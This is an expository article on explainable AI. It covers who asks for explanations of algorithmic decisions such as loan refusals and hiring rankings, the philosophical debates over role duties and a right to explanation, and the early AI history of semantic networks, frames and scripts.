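# Explainable AI: the social roles that call for explanations, and the history of the term

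## What explainable AI is and who asks for explanations

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the research and methods meant to let people understand why an AI system produced a given output. The output may be a diagnosis, a credit score, a prediction about a defendant seeking bail, or a paragraph of text. Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, describe the field broadly enough to include both programs that follow fixed rules and systems that learn from data. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe its aim as methods and tools that help developers, end users and others understand how a model behaves and why it produces its outputs. Both descriptions require someone to understand the system, which most people could not do from a printout of every number inside it.

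An explanation is an account of how or why a system reached an output, while a justification is an account of why the output, or the rule behind it, is right. Suppose a bank's system refuses a loan because the applicant has held her job for less than a year. That reason explains the refusal, but it doesn't establish whether short employment predicts missed payments or whether, if it does, a bank ought to count it against people. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the XAI programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, credit the computer scientist Ed Felten with stating clearly that people may understand how an algorithm works and still ask how it fits a legal or moral code. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), on software that analyses tissue samples, uses the separate term "justifiability"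 for the ability to defend an output. People ordinarily use "why?" to ask for either an explanation or a justification, and a refused applicant may well want both.

### Written rules and learned models

An expert system is a program that gives advice by applying rules drawn from human experts. Each rule has a condition and a conclusion, such as "if the applicant missed two payments last year and offers no collateral, recommend refusal." The program applies the rules whose conditions match the facts of a case, and the conclusion of one rule can satisfy the condition of another. MYCIN, which advised physicians on infections in the 1970s, worked this way. Because a person wrote each rule as a statement about patients or borrowers, a reader can in principle follow the program by reading the rules it applied. But *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues,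 2020) recounts that the rules of the early expert systems grew so complex that users could not easily understand them.

A learned model gets its behaviour from data. Developers choose a general mathematical form with adjustable numbers, the parameters, and supply a large set of past cases whose outcomes they know. A fitting procedure then changes the parameters until the model's outputs come close to those outcomes. Nobody writes a rule about borrowers. If the form is simple enough the result is still readable. A linear credit model might look like this:

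log-odds of default = b₀ + b₁ × (interest rate) + b₂ × (size of loan) + …

Log-odds is a scale of likelihood, and b₁ is how much each extra point on the interest rate adds to the predicted risk for any borrower. A neural network passes its inputs through many layers of such sums, with a non-linear step after each. No single number in it gives the effect of the interest rate, which may depend on everything else in the application. Beaudouin and colleagues describe the internal parameters of such networks as virtually incomprehensible to humans.

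Jung and Bracke (2019), who worked at the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), compared a machine learning model with a simple linear one for predicting mortgage default, using data on 6 million UK mortgages. For a sample of mortgages, they plotted how the interest rate influenced the predicted risk. The linear model produced a straight line, which a reader can extend to an interest rate of 10%, beyond the range of the data. The machine learning model produced a muddled scatter that went up and down, so the only way to learn what it would predict at 10% is to test it. Even so, the two models had broadly similar key drivers overall, and the age of the mortgage was the most important in both.

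Lenders accept models that are harder to explain for the sake of accuracy. Wang, Lesner and colleagues, in *Using Small Business Banking Data for Explainable Credit Risk Scoring*, found that a model built from many small decision trees beat a traditional scorecard by 7% on the K-S statistic, which measures how well a score separates borrowers who repay from those who do not. Because lending regulations require specific, understandable reasons for credit decisions, the team also had to develop a technique for explaining the model's scores.

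They could have looked instead for an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow directly, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree. Moshkovitz and colleagues prefer such models where they are feasible, but point out that for many modern systems, including large language models, nobody knows how to build one. The alternative is a post-hoc explanation, computed after the fact for a model that does not supply one itself. Jung and Bracke run many tests on their mortgage model without looking inside it, and infer from the results which inputs drove a decision, such as the high price of the house. Another approach is to fit a simpler model to the complex one's outputs and examine the simpler model. Both approaches produce estimates that can be wrong, so an applicant might receive a clear reason that had little to do with her refusal. Researchers use the word faithfulness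 for the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the output.

The terms "explainable", "interpretable" and "transparent" have no agreed definitions. Beaudouin and colleagues treat explainability and interpretability as synonyms and place both under transparency, but acknowledge that other writers place transparency under explainability. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reserves "explainable" for black-box models that come with an approximate explanation, and "interpretable" for models that developers and domain experts can understand directly. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), guidance that the US standards agency is now revising, associates transparency with what happened in a system, explainability with how the system made a decision, and interpretability with why it made that decision and what the decision means for the user. Of the 15 practitioners interviewed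 for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 7 thought explainability and interpretability were interchangeable, and 10 took interpretability to mean understanding the model itself, including its inner workings, which is close to what NIST means by explainability. A contract requirement for an "interpretable" system could therefore mean quite different things depending on who drafted it.

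In *GFGE*, Zhong (2026) attributes these differences largely to the intuitions of separate disciplines. Researchers seldom try to settle them. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 617 XAI papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found that only 11% formally defined what the explanations were supposed to achieve. Such definitions are clearly rare, though the figure is rough because a language model read the papers. It agreed with the researchers on 88% of the 25 answers they checked by hand.

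*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) usefully includes the audience in its definitions. It defines explainability as the degree to which a system can clarify the cause of its outputs, and transparency as the degree to which the system provides information about its internal workings and training data. Interpretability is the degree to which a particular person or other agent gains that information and can use it. A system can therefore be interpretable to the engineer who built it but not to the person whose loan it helped to refuse.

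### One refused loan

A social role is a recognised position, such as physician, judge or lender, that carries duties towards particular people. The duties come with the position, so a new loan officer has the same duties to the bank's applicants as her predecessor had. The role holder is the person or body that must answer for a decision, whether or not a machine helped to make it. The decision subject is the person the decision is about.

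Suppose a bank uses a machine-learning model to estimate the chance that an applicant will default on a loan. The model rates one applicant a poor risk, and the loan officer turns her down. The applicant, the officer, the model's developer and the financial regulator may all ask why.

The applicant asks only about the decision in her own case. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, suppose that she wants the main reasons for the rejection and some idea of what she could do to reverse it. But Moshkovitz and colleagues observe that an explanation may be perfectly faithful to a model and still be useless in practice if it points to a person's age, which can't be changed.

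The loan officer needs to know whether the model's recommendation is sound in this case, and Arya and colleagues suggest looking at similar people in the data who got the same result. That explanation is of little use to the applicant. *Generating User-friendly Explanations for Loan Denials using GANs* (2019) has almost exactly this example: a statement that person A was refused because her credit score resembled person B's might help an engineer, but offers a loan applicant little or nothing. It may also be improper because it can reveal person B's data, and Tomsett and colleagues mention the possibility of withholding explanations by analogy from some of the people who ask.

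To the developer, a single refusal is mostly a clue about how the model works. She wants to know where the model is more or less confident, so that she can improve it, and whether it relies on something irrelevant. The stock example, which Beaudouin and colleagues repeat, is an image classifier that mistakes a dog for a wolf because there is snow in the picture. A credit model can make the same kind of mistake with an irrelevant feature that is harder to spot.

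The regulator is concerned with how the system behaves as a whole and whether it complies with the law. Each refusal might have a respectable reason even though the refusals together fall unfairly on one group. Specialists therefore distinguish local explanations, which cover a single output, from global explanations, which cover the entire model. Jung and Bracke built one kind of global explanation by averaging over thousands of local ones. They add that a bank manager or regulator may also want to understand the model's underlying mechanics, and that the hardest question to answer fully is how a model will treat new kinds of data.

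These people's interests can also clash. A lender may not want its system to be highly interpretable to an applicant, because if she knows exactly how the model scores her, she might raise her score without becoming more likely to repay. The FCA's *Explaining why the computer says 'no'*, by staff of the UK's financial regulators, argues for "sufficient interpretability" and says the right amount may depend heavily on the use and on who is asking.

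### Two ways of sorting the askers

Tomsett and colleagues sort people, or other agents, by their relation to a machine learning system. Creators build or own the system. Operators give it inputs and receive its outputs, and executors use its outputs to make decisions. Decision-subjects are the people those decisions affect, and data-subjects are the people whose personal data was used to train it. Examiners audit or investigate the system.

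Most roles in the loan case are easy to assign, but the loan officer's is not. She is an operator because she runs the system and tells the applicant the result. In their reading, the executors are more senior employees, who set the business logic that turns a score into a refusal. An applicant who asks the officer for a justification may therefore be asking someone who did not help set the policy. The scheme also includes earlier borrowers whose records the developers used to train the model, a group missing from the four askers. These borrowers may want to know whether deleting their data would change anything. Deletion would not affect a neural network until someone retrained it, but it would immediately affect a method that compares each new applicant with stored cases.

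Langer and colleagues divide stakeholders into five classes and are more interested in what each class wants. Users, such as loan officers, doctors and judges, want a usable system and a sense of how far to trust it. Developers want to verify that the system works as intended and to improve its performance. Affected parties, such as loan applicants, want fair and ethical treatment. Deployers, who decide where to use a system, want other people to accept it and want it to comply with the law. Regulators want trustworthy systems and someone to hold accountable when things go wrong. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) still uses these classes in work on the European Union's AI Act.

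| Who asks | What the asker wants to know | Role in Tomsett and colleagues | Class in Langer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Why the bank refused her, and what would change the result | Decision-subject | Affected party |
| Loan officer | Whether the recommendation is sound for this applicant | Operator | User |
| Developer | Where the model goes wrong, and how to improve it | Creator | Developer |
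| Regulator | Whether the system as a whole complies with the law | Examiner | Regulator |

The list of wants draws on more than 100 publications, but Langer and colleagues warn that most of these only claim that XAI can satisfy a given want, without testing it. They also note that where a paper named no stakeholder, they assigned one themselves, mostly by common sense. They distinguish judging whether a system is fair from making it fair, which enthusiasts for XAI tend to conflate. An explanation can enable an applicant to judge a system's fairness and may show someone what to repair, but it does not itself make the system fair.

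It is doubtful whether explainability work in practice serves everyone who asks for explanations. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explainability methods. Enhancing trust was a goal for 58.8% of them and debugging for 52.9%, but only 8.8% mentioned compliance with regulations. The sample is small, and a survey of bank compliance departments would no doubt give different results.

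*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) argues that schemes for sorting people by role are too coarse, depict roles as fairly static, and confuse what people know with what they need. An auditor, for example, may want the same detail about individual cases as a developer but lack the developer's skills. Both classifications do, however, allow one person to hold several roles. A driver who uses a route-planning app is an operator, executor and decision-subject at once.

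However, neither classification settles who owes an explanation to whom, because both classify people by their relation to a system, whereas social roles relate people to each other. For example, Tomsett and colleagues considered a system that advises doctors on diagnosis and treatment. They debated whether the executor was the doctor, who uses the system's advice to propose treatments, or the patient, who ultimately decides. They were more confident that a body such as the UK's General Medical Council would hold the doctor responsible.

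## Why a system in a human role is asked for reasons

On one view, a person's role determines whether they owe an explanation and to whom. A loan officer owes a refused applicant reasons because she is a loan officer, even if she did all the calculations by hand. An algorithm matters on this view only because it has taken over part of her work.

The idea that AI systems are asked for reasons because they fill human roles can be a claim about duty (who must answer to whom once a machine is involved) or about causes (why people began asking AI systems for reasons). The two claims need separate evidence, because loan officers might owe applicants reasons even if engineers had built every XAI tool to find bugs.

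The claim about duty rests on four premises:

1. Some roles oblige whoever holds them to give particular people reasons for particular decisions.
2. The obligation stays in force when the role holder relies on a machine.
3. When she adopts a machine's output, the reasons for her decision include whatever led to that output.
4. She can give those reasons only if she has an explanation of the output.

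If all four hold, anyone who relies on a system in such a role needs an explanation of what it recommends.

### Which roles owe reasons

In *Explanatory Obligations*, Khalifa and Millson (2020) defend a strong form of premise 1. They argue that a person must explain why something is so exactly when she has a role-responsibility to answer that question. The loan officer would have to answer the applicant, but a cleaner who happened to have seen the file would not.

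On a competing view, reasons are needed whenever a decision can seriously affect other people, whatever the decision-maker's role. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, attributes this view to the philosopher Scott Robbins. People have to explain why they hit someone, but not why they want Chinese food for dinner. Likewise, nobody minded that the moves of the Go-playing program AlphaGo were hard to explain, because those moves could not harm anyone.

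High stakes alone cannot explain why some decision-makers are expected to give reasons and others are not. A criminal jury in England or the United States ordinarily announces its verdict without reasons, although few decisions matter more to the defendant, while the judge who sentences the same defendant is expected to explain the sentence. In most other cases it is hard to tell whether the demand for reasons comes from the stakes or from the role, because high stakes and reason-giving roles usually go together.

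Juries show that a role can carry authority without requiring reasons. They are sometimes raised as an objection to the role account, but the account doesn't depend on every role with authority requiring reasons. The example does show that the account explains nothing unless we can say what a role requires before looking at what people demand of the machine. Juries also have other safeguards: the parties present evidence in open court, the judge instructs the jurors on the law, and the jurors have to persuade one another. A single opaque model in the jury's place would lack at least the last of these, so it would not be surprising if people asked it for reasons.

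Premise 2, that the obligation survives the use of a machine, faces a different objection. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that people who seek explanations for moral reasons want something that is difficult, if not impossible, to get from automated systems. In a passage quoted on the website downes.ca, she adds that when we ask for reasons, we treat the source of a decision as a rational being, and that we might as well ask a cloud why it rained as ask an automated system for its reasons. This is an objection to the idea that the machine inherits the loan officer's duty. But if the officer still has the duty, the applicant can ask the officer, who is a rational being, though it remains uncertain whether the officer can find out enough to answer.

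### Herbert, April and the hiring system

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a person often can't answer for a decision without an explanation. In their example, Herbert, a human resources manager, has to fill an important management post. If he turns down April, a Black applicant, because of her race and gender, people can rightly blame him. If a fully automated system ranks April last for the same reason, no person has excluded her, so it seems that nobody is to blame, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

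Baum and colleagues want to close the gap partly because someone who can expect blame has an incentive to decide carefully. They also think April has a claim to justice. People built and installed the system that harmed her, so she should be able to hold someone to account, whereas the victim of a natural disaster has nobody to resent.

Often she could not blame the developer or whoever bought the system. So many people contribute to such a system that it may be impossible to hold any of them responsible for the outcome, and even careful testing may miss the bias. The system may also be the least biased that anyone could have built, in which case its makers did nothing wrong. Baum and colleagues conclude that the final decision should often stay with a person like Herbert, who sees the recommendation and can reject it.

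Giving Herbert the final word is not enough to make him responsible. According to a widely discussed condition, an agent is responsible for an action only if she is in a position to know what she is doing under the descriptions that matter. Someone who flips a light switch and, through an unforeseeable fault, electrocutes a neighbour is responsible for flipping the switch but not directly for the electrocution. If Herbert follows an accredited system whose bias he has no cause to suspect, he knows that he is rejecting April but not that he is discriminating against her. His role helps determine which description matters, because choosing candidates fairly is part of his job. An explanation would put him in a better position to know what he is doing. If it showed that the system had relied on April's university, hobbies and zip code, he might notice that the university was a historically Black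 college and look again.

Baum and colleagues then consider a case in which Herbert and the system disagree. Herbert has gone through the top ten applications himself and put April among his best three. She has more relevant experience than most, great grades from Yale, a useful foreign language and some work experience abroad. These are good but not conclusive reasons to hire her. The system leaves her out of its top three without explanation. It may have a bug or be biased against women of colour. Or it may have picked up a pattern that Herbert missed, that people with exactly this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs, in which case his reasons for hiring her add up to a reason against. Baum and colleagues argue that because Herbert cannot tell which explanation is right, his choice is arbitrary whether he keeps April or drops her, and he is not directly responsible for it.

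They argue that this leads to a dilemma. When Herbert and the system agree, the recommendation makes no difference to what he does. When they disagree and his own reasons are inconclusive, an unexplained recommendation undermines the responsibility he was put there to bear.

To resolve the disagreement, Herbert needs reasons that he can compare with his own. If he and the system differ over a fact, such as how much experience April has, he can check her file. But they may share the facts and weigh them differently. In one version of the case, both have the information that April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. In the system's ranking, the bribe cancels the value of the degree and also counts against April's integrity. Herbert, who has low morals in this version, sees the bribe as a sign of a rich and well-connected family that could be an asset to the company. It would not help him much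 to learn that the system would have recommended April if there had been no bribe, because he still couldn't tell whether the bribe counted against her or merely cancelled the value of her degree.

The dilemma slightly understates the value of an unexplained recommendation. If two assessors work separately and agree, each has some evidence of being right, so a matching recommendation can reasonably make Herbert more confident. An unexplained disagreement can still prompt him to reread April's file or consult a colleague. Baum and colleagues concede that track records may settle some disagreements, but note that his record and the system's may be equally good, and that it is hard to define a good record in hiring. They also accept unexplained outputs where little is at stake, as with film recommendations, and perhaps in self-driving cars, where there may be no time for an explanation before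 handing control to a human. They therefore support premise 4 for many decisions, but not all.

Herbert must also be able to recognise a bad reason. According to Buijsman, Robbins objects that if people already know which considerations are acceptable, they could write them into an ordinary program and do without machine learning. Buijsman answers that we can judge far more than we can write down. Most of us can tell a good driver from a bad one, but would struggle to describe fully how to drive.

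### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The bioethicist Alex John London made a much broader argument from track records in 2019. As Buijsman quotes him, clinicians prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without being certain why it works. Doctors have sometimes harmed patients by relying on persuasive theories. London concludes that we should choose algorithms as we ought to choose drugs, by testing whether they work. Durán and Jongsma, whom Buijsman also discusses, reach a similar position through reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can explain how.

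Buijsman replies that aspirin is a treatment, whereas the algorithm helps to choose treatments. A doctor who can't explain how lithium works can still explain why she prescribed it, by citing the diagnosis, clinical trials and her experience with similar patients. He admits that this doesn't fully settle the matter, since we may trust doctors, too, because of their record and not the reasons they give.

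London shows that premise 4 is too strict as stated. "This system did well in trials on patients like you" is a reason, and a doctor can give it without knowing what happened inside the system. Whether it is sufficient depends on the role. Doctor and patient normally want the same thing, and they can often find out whether the treatment worked. But a lender and an applicant have partly opposed interests, and the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. An applicant who is told only that the model is usually right can't tell whether it was right about her, and has no information she could correct.

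*Mind the Gap!* (Keenan and Sokol, 2023) gives a sociological account of why the demand varies in this way. It draws on the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that society consists of communication, not of individual people. In his theory, modern society divides into systems such as law, science and medicine, each with its own way of deciding what to accept. Law, for example, uses legal procedures to establish what is legal, and science uses experiments to establish what is true. An explanation succeeds if it allows a statement to be accepted or rejected with enough confidence within one of these systems. The same medical prediction may therefore need one explanation in a hospital and a different one in a lawsuit.

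Qualified people inside organisations used to do most of the work of examining evidence and vouching for it. Keenan and Sokol argue that XAI has to do the same job as these intermediaries, but they also describe cases in which other arrangements do it. Doctors do not normally question blood test results, because the manufacturer, the certifying body and the technician who inspects the machine have taken on the uncertainty. When doctors were confronted with a prediction from Sepsis Watch, a model used in clinical care, they said they wanted to understand the causation. Because the model was "totally uninterpretable", its developers focused on demonstrating that it worked within existing social relations.

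Premise 3, that a machine's reasons become part of the role holder's own, does not apply to the blood test, because a doctor can take the result as a fact and do the reasoning herself. A recommendation to drop April is different because the reasons have already been weighed, so if Herbert adopts it, he adopts reasons he may not know. A credit score is hard to place because it looks like a measurement but already includes much of the weighing that goes into a judgement.

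Keenan and Sokol's theory describes such differences better than it predicts them. Whether doctors insist on an explanation or do without one, the theory can account for it afterward, by saying either that medicine required the explanation or that it had a substitute. Keenan and Sokol themselves call the theory highly abstract.

### The applicant's claim

Herbert needs reasons to decide well, but April needs them for a different purpose, and Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* bases a moral right on her need. In Vredenburgh's account, a right limits what decision-makers may do. It must protect an important, widely shared and threatened interest better than the alternatives would, without imposing too great a burden.

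Vredenburgh calls this an interest in informed self-advocacy, which means being able to represent one's interests to the people who make the rules, plan one's conduct around the rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. Josef K., in Kafka's *The Trial*, can do none of these because the authorities arrest and eventually execute him without telling him the charge. Her real-life example is IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C., introduced in 2009 to identify poorly performing teachers. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why.

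Vredenburgh argues that informed self-advocacy matters most in hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid. Those at the top have the power, and knowledge of the rules is scattered through the organisation. A bureaucracy can be as opaque as any neural network, and she says her argument does not depend on anything special to algorithms, which supports the claim that the demand for explanations does not come from the algorithm. But she bases the duty to explain on an institution's power over people, whereas Khalifa and Millson base it on a responsibility to answer a particular question.

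Evidence that something has gone wrong is often not enough for people to dispute a decision. Vredenburgh considers Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs for which he was qualified and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about eighteen months earlier. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants do not have such help and would not have known how to interpret the score. They need to know why the employer considers a feature relevant before they can dispute its use.

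She proposes a right to two kinds of explanation, neither of which requires a full history of any one decision. A normative explanation gives the relevant rule and the main reasons for it, so that people can comment on the rule or contest how someone applied it. A causal explanation describes what generally brings about the outcome people want, so that they can change what they do.

Vredenburgh limits the right in this way because a simple explanation might leave out what matters, a detailed one might be useful only to experts, and tailoring one to every individual would be too expensive. Her solution is a high-level description of the rules, with experts available to help for free. She gives the example of an Australian welfare algorithm that spread people's yearly income evenly over fortnights, and so sent mistaken debt notices to people with seasonal work. One can see what is wrong with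 that method without examining any claimant's file.

McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) point out in *Artificial intelligence explainability* that most XAI tools may show which features carried weight in a model, but do not supply good reasons for giving them that weight. A feature gets its weight from its success in producing accurate results during training, so any justification must refer to decisions that people made when they developed the model.

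Other philosophers base the right on something else or reject it. Kim and Routledge (2021), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, base it on trust between a business and the people it deals with. Taylor recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases there is no moral right to an explanation, even if the law grants one, because such a right would be unnecessary, impossible to fulfil or not the best way to get people what they want from it. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right.

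Behm's case can be read either way. He was able to file a complaint without receiving any explanation, and a regulator that audited personality tests might protect more applicants than a letter to each of them would. But auditors have to look for the right problems, and an applicant who knows the employer's reasons can raise one they did not anticipate, though how often that happens is an empirical question.

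### Whether machines face a double standard

In 2019 the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues objected that people hold machines to a standard of transparency that humans do not meet. A loan officer cannot report what went on in her brain, and she may have thought of her stated reasons only after she decided.

Baum and colleagues accept part of this. They say that our explanations of human actions often approximate far more complex processes and usually mention only one or a few considerations. They similarly ask a machine to give the most relevant considerations and indicate how each one counted. But they ask more of the machine, because the considerations it gives must really have contributed to the output, and Herbert's colleagues have no good way of checking that about him.

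Vredenburgh holds that the requirements for algorithms should be as stringent as those for people, if not more so, since techniques for explaining algorithms are available and cheap. This argument is persuasive only to the extent that the explanations they produce are true. Karlan and Kugelberg object that defenders of a right to explanation have no good ground for demanding more justification for certain automated decisions than for similar decisions in science policy.

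If the duty belongs to the role, the same standard should apply to any person or system that fills it. A lender never had to explain fully how its staff reached their decisions, so it need not explain fully how its model does, but it must still give the reasons it always had to give. There may also be a case for asking somewhat more of the model, because a flaw in it can affect everyone who applies, while one officer's prejudice affects only the applicants who come to her desk. Applicants also can't argue with the model as they can with an officer.

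### Rival explanations of the demand

None of this shows that people work on explainable AI because of duties of office. Developers may simply want to find faults. McDermid and colleagues note that much work on explainability is meant to help developers guide model development, and in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, debugging was a much more common goal than compliance. People may also ask for explanations because learned models are opaque, and would stop asking if they could read them. Or vendors may offer explanations because customers won't buy a product without them, or staff won't use it.

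These accounts lead to different predictions:

| Proposed source of the demand | If people can read the model | If the model is opaque but thoroughly proven |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of the role | Demand continues wherever the role owes reasons | Demand continues wherever the role owes reasons |
| Debugging | Demand continues until developers have fixed the faults | Demand mostly disappears |
| Opacity of learned models | Demand disappears | Demand continues in every role |
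| Commercial acceptance | Demand continues if buyers still hesitate | Demand disappears once buyers are satisfied |

AlphaGo counts against the opacity account, because it was thoroughly opaque and hardly anyone thought it owed an explanation. Expert systems count against it too. MYCIN ran on written rules, yet its team built in explanations, partly so that physicians would accept its advice. But the need for commercial acceptance explains that history about as well as the role account does, and the two explanations are hard to separate. A physician may refuse to use an unexplained program because she will have to answer for what she does with it.

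One way to separate them would be to give physicians the same advice from the same program and vary who has to answer for the result. If the demand comes from the role, physicians who must justify the treatment to a patient or a colleague should ask for more reasons than those who need not. Another way would be to tell users that an explanation they found convincing did not match what produced the output. A vendor concerned only with acceptance could keep using an explanation that still sells the product, but a physician who must give her patient the real reasons could not. A third comparison, over time, would distinguish requests made for debugging. Developers should ask for fewer explanations as a model's error rate falls, but requests from refused applicants should not fall with it, because each applicant is asking about a new decision.

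## The confusion over knowledge structures in early AI

Printing the human-written rules that a program like MYCIN used explains its advice only if each rule has a definite meaning and the program treats it as having that meaning. In the 1970s several researchers noticed that much of what their colleagues stored in programs did not meet this condition. One diagram could stand for two or three different facts, and programmers often saw meaning in a diagram that no program could extract.

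The criticism concerned knowledge structures, the data structures programmers use to record what someone knows. Rules are one kind, and the other main kinds at the time were semantic networks, frames and scripts.

### Networks, frames and scripts

Sowa (1987), in *Semantic Networks*, defines a semantic network as a graph of interconnected nodes and arcs, and notes that philosophers, psychologists and linguists used such graphs long before anyone put one on a computer. Each node stands for a thing or a concept, and each arc, or link, has a label for a relation between two nodes. Ross Quillian brought the idea into AI with a 1966 doctoral thesis that modelled how people remember the meanings of words. A small network in his style might contain these links:

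```
canary  --IS-A-->    bird
bird    --IS-A-->    animal
canary  --COLOUR-->  yellow
animal  --HAS-->     skin
```

"Canary" has no direct link to "skin", so to find out whether a canary has skin, a program starts at "canary", follows the IS-A links up to "animal" and finds the answer there. Programmers call this inheritance, and it saves them from recording skin for every species. Quillian's own program also compared words by searching outward from each until the two searches met. Starting from "cry" and "comfort", it arrived at "sad", since crying makes a sad sound and comforting can make someone less sad.

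Marvin Minsky of MIT thought that most theories in AI and psychology used ingredients that were too small and too unstructured to account for common sense. Minsky (1974), in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, proposed larger units called frames. A frame is a data structure for a stereotyped situation, such as a child's birthday party. Its top levels hold whatever is always true of the situation. Below them are slots for the details of a particular case, and Minsky allowed each slot to set conditions on what may fill it. A slot normally starts with a default value, which the program keeps until it learns something different:

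```
BIRTHDAY PARTY
  host:    must be a person   (default: a child)
  guests:  must be people     (default: the host's friends)
  gift:    must be a thing    (default: a toy)
  food:    must be edible     (default: cake)
```

If a program with this frame is told only that Jane is going to Jack's party, it makes Jack the host and assumes that there will be cake and that Jane will bring a toy. If it is later told that Jack's parents are serving fruit, it drops the assumption about cake.

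A script is much like a frame for a sequence of events. Schank and Abelson's *Scripts, plans, goals, and understanding* (1977) made the restaurant script the standard example. The customer enters, sits down, orders, eats, pays and leaves. The script also has roles, such as waiter, and props, such as a menu. Schank's group at Yale wrote a program called SAM, the Script Applier Mechanism, that used scripts to answer questions about stories. In one story, John orders a hot dog at a restaurant, but there are none. He asks for a hamburger instead, gets a burnt one and leaves. The story doesn't mention a chair or a bill. Asked whether John sat down, SAM answers "Probably", because sitting down is a step in the script. Asked whether he paid, it answers that he did not, because he was angry about the hamburger and left.

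The book's subtitle is "an inquiry into human knowledge structures", and its introduction presents making sense of the world as a problem that people and machines share. The word "script" therefore referred to three things: what people know about restaurants, the form in which human memory stores that knowledge, and a list in a computer. These are different things, since people know how restaurants work whatever form their memories take, and the list can produce good answers even if nothing in anyone's head resembles it.

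The psychologist Gordon Bower and his colleagues (1979) used "script" for a structure in a person's memory and treated the theory as an elaboration of Minsky's frames. They found that readers of stories about such routines tended to misremember unstated steps as part of the text. This is good evidence that people fill in the missing steps, as SAM did, but much weaker evidence that human memory stores those steps in anything like SAM's format.

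### What a link means

Woods (1975), in *What's in a Link*, complained that there was no theory of semantic networks and that researchers seldom specified what their links meant. His simplest example is a node with two links, one to "telephone" as its broader concept and one to "black" as a modifier:

```
N1  --SUPERC-->  TELEPHONE
    --MOD----->  BLACK
```

The node might stand for the concept of a black telephone. Or whoever drew it might have meant that telephones are black, in which case Woods wants to know whether this means all telephones or only some. In logic, the readings look quite different. Here ∀x means "for every x", ∃x "there is at least one x", ∧ "and", → "if … then", and ≡ "exactly when":

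| Reading | In logic | Does it follow that a new telephone is black? | Does it follow that a black telephone exists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of "black telephone" | ∀x (BlackTelephone(x) ≡ Telephone(x) ∧ Black(x)) | No | No |
| General claim about telephones | ∀x (Telephone(x) → Black(x)) | Yes | No |
| Claim that such an object exists | ∃x (Telephone(x) ∧ Black(x)) | No | Yes |

One red telephone would refute the general claim and leave the definition and the existence claim untouched.

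In a lender's network, the two links might lead to "self-employed applicant" and "high risk". Read as a definition, they only set up a category, which may be empty. Read as a general claim, they count against every self-employed person who applies. Read as an existence claim, the lender learns nothing useful from them about the applicant at the desk. A loan officer who gives a refused applicant a printout of the two links has not yet given a reason for the refusal.

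Asking the programmer what the links were supposed to mean isn't enough either, because the program's behaviour depends on the procedures that operate on them. Woods insists that a reader's intuition can't replace knowing how the machine will distinguish between kinds of link. A programmer may intend a link as a definition while the code treats it as a general claim. The printout would then be a poor guide to why the program reached its conclusion, even though every word in it came from the program's memory.

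Woods distinguishes structural links, which specify what a node stands for, from assertional links, which add a fact about it. If the telephone node is a definition, its links to "telephone" and "black" are both structural. If it is a claim about telephones, the link to "telephone" is structural and the link to "black" is assertional, and the programmer must still indicate whether the claim covers all telephones or only some.

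Many networks lost the distinction between facts that identify a thing and new information about it. To store the sentence "The dog that bit the man had rabies," they usually created one node for the dog and recorded there that it bit the man and had rabies. But "The dog that had rabies bit the man" produces the same network. In the first sentence, the bite identifies the dog and the rabies is the new information, and the reverse is true in the second. Woods suggested giving each node a link, which he called EGO, to record what the node was created to represent.

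Even a link for a person's height can change meaning from one use to the next. A programmer might record that John is six feet tall with a HEIGHT link from "John" to "6 feet". If she then learns only that John is taller than that, she may put "greater than 6 feet" at the end of the same link, which now leads to a condition on the value instead of the value itself. If she learns that John is taller than Sue, she needs a node for each person's height so that she can relate the two. And if she records that John hit Mary with a HIT link between them, the label no longer names an attribute of John. Each step looks natural because a reader can turn each diagram back into English, but a program can't do that unless someone has written different procedures for the different cases.

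Nodes also do not always correspond one-to-one with real things. Someone who says "I need a wrench" may have no particular wrench in mind, and there may be none in the house, but the network still needs a node for the wrench. "The morning star" and "the evening star" need separate nodes because a person can know one description without knowing that the other fits the same planet, so a program that counted nodes would count that planet twice. Woods concluded that some nodes must stand for descriptions, and that a network needs a way to mark which descriptions fit something real.

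Sentences with "every" and "some" caused the most trouble. Consider "Every integer is greater than some integer." According to Woods, most working networks attached "every" and "some" to their nouns as if they were adjectives like "black". This loses the difference between two claims:

∀x ∃y (x > y): for each integer there is a smaller one, though not always the same one.

∃y ∀x (x > y): there is a single integer that every integer is greater than.

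The first formula is true and the second is false, yet both produce the same network.

Woods described three repairs. Stuart Shapiro had already made "every" and "some" into nodes of their own, arranged in order. Martin Kay had proposed a link from each "some" to every "every" on which it depends, so the smaller integer would link to the larger one. Woods added a method from formal logic, in which one treats "is greater than some integer" as a single property and then asserts that every integer has it.

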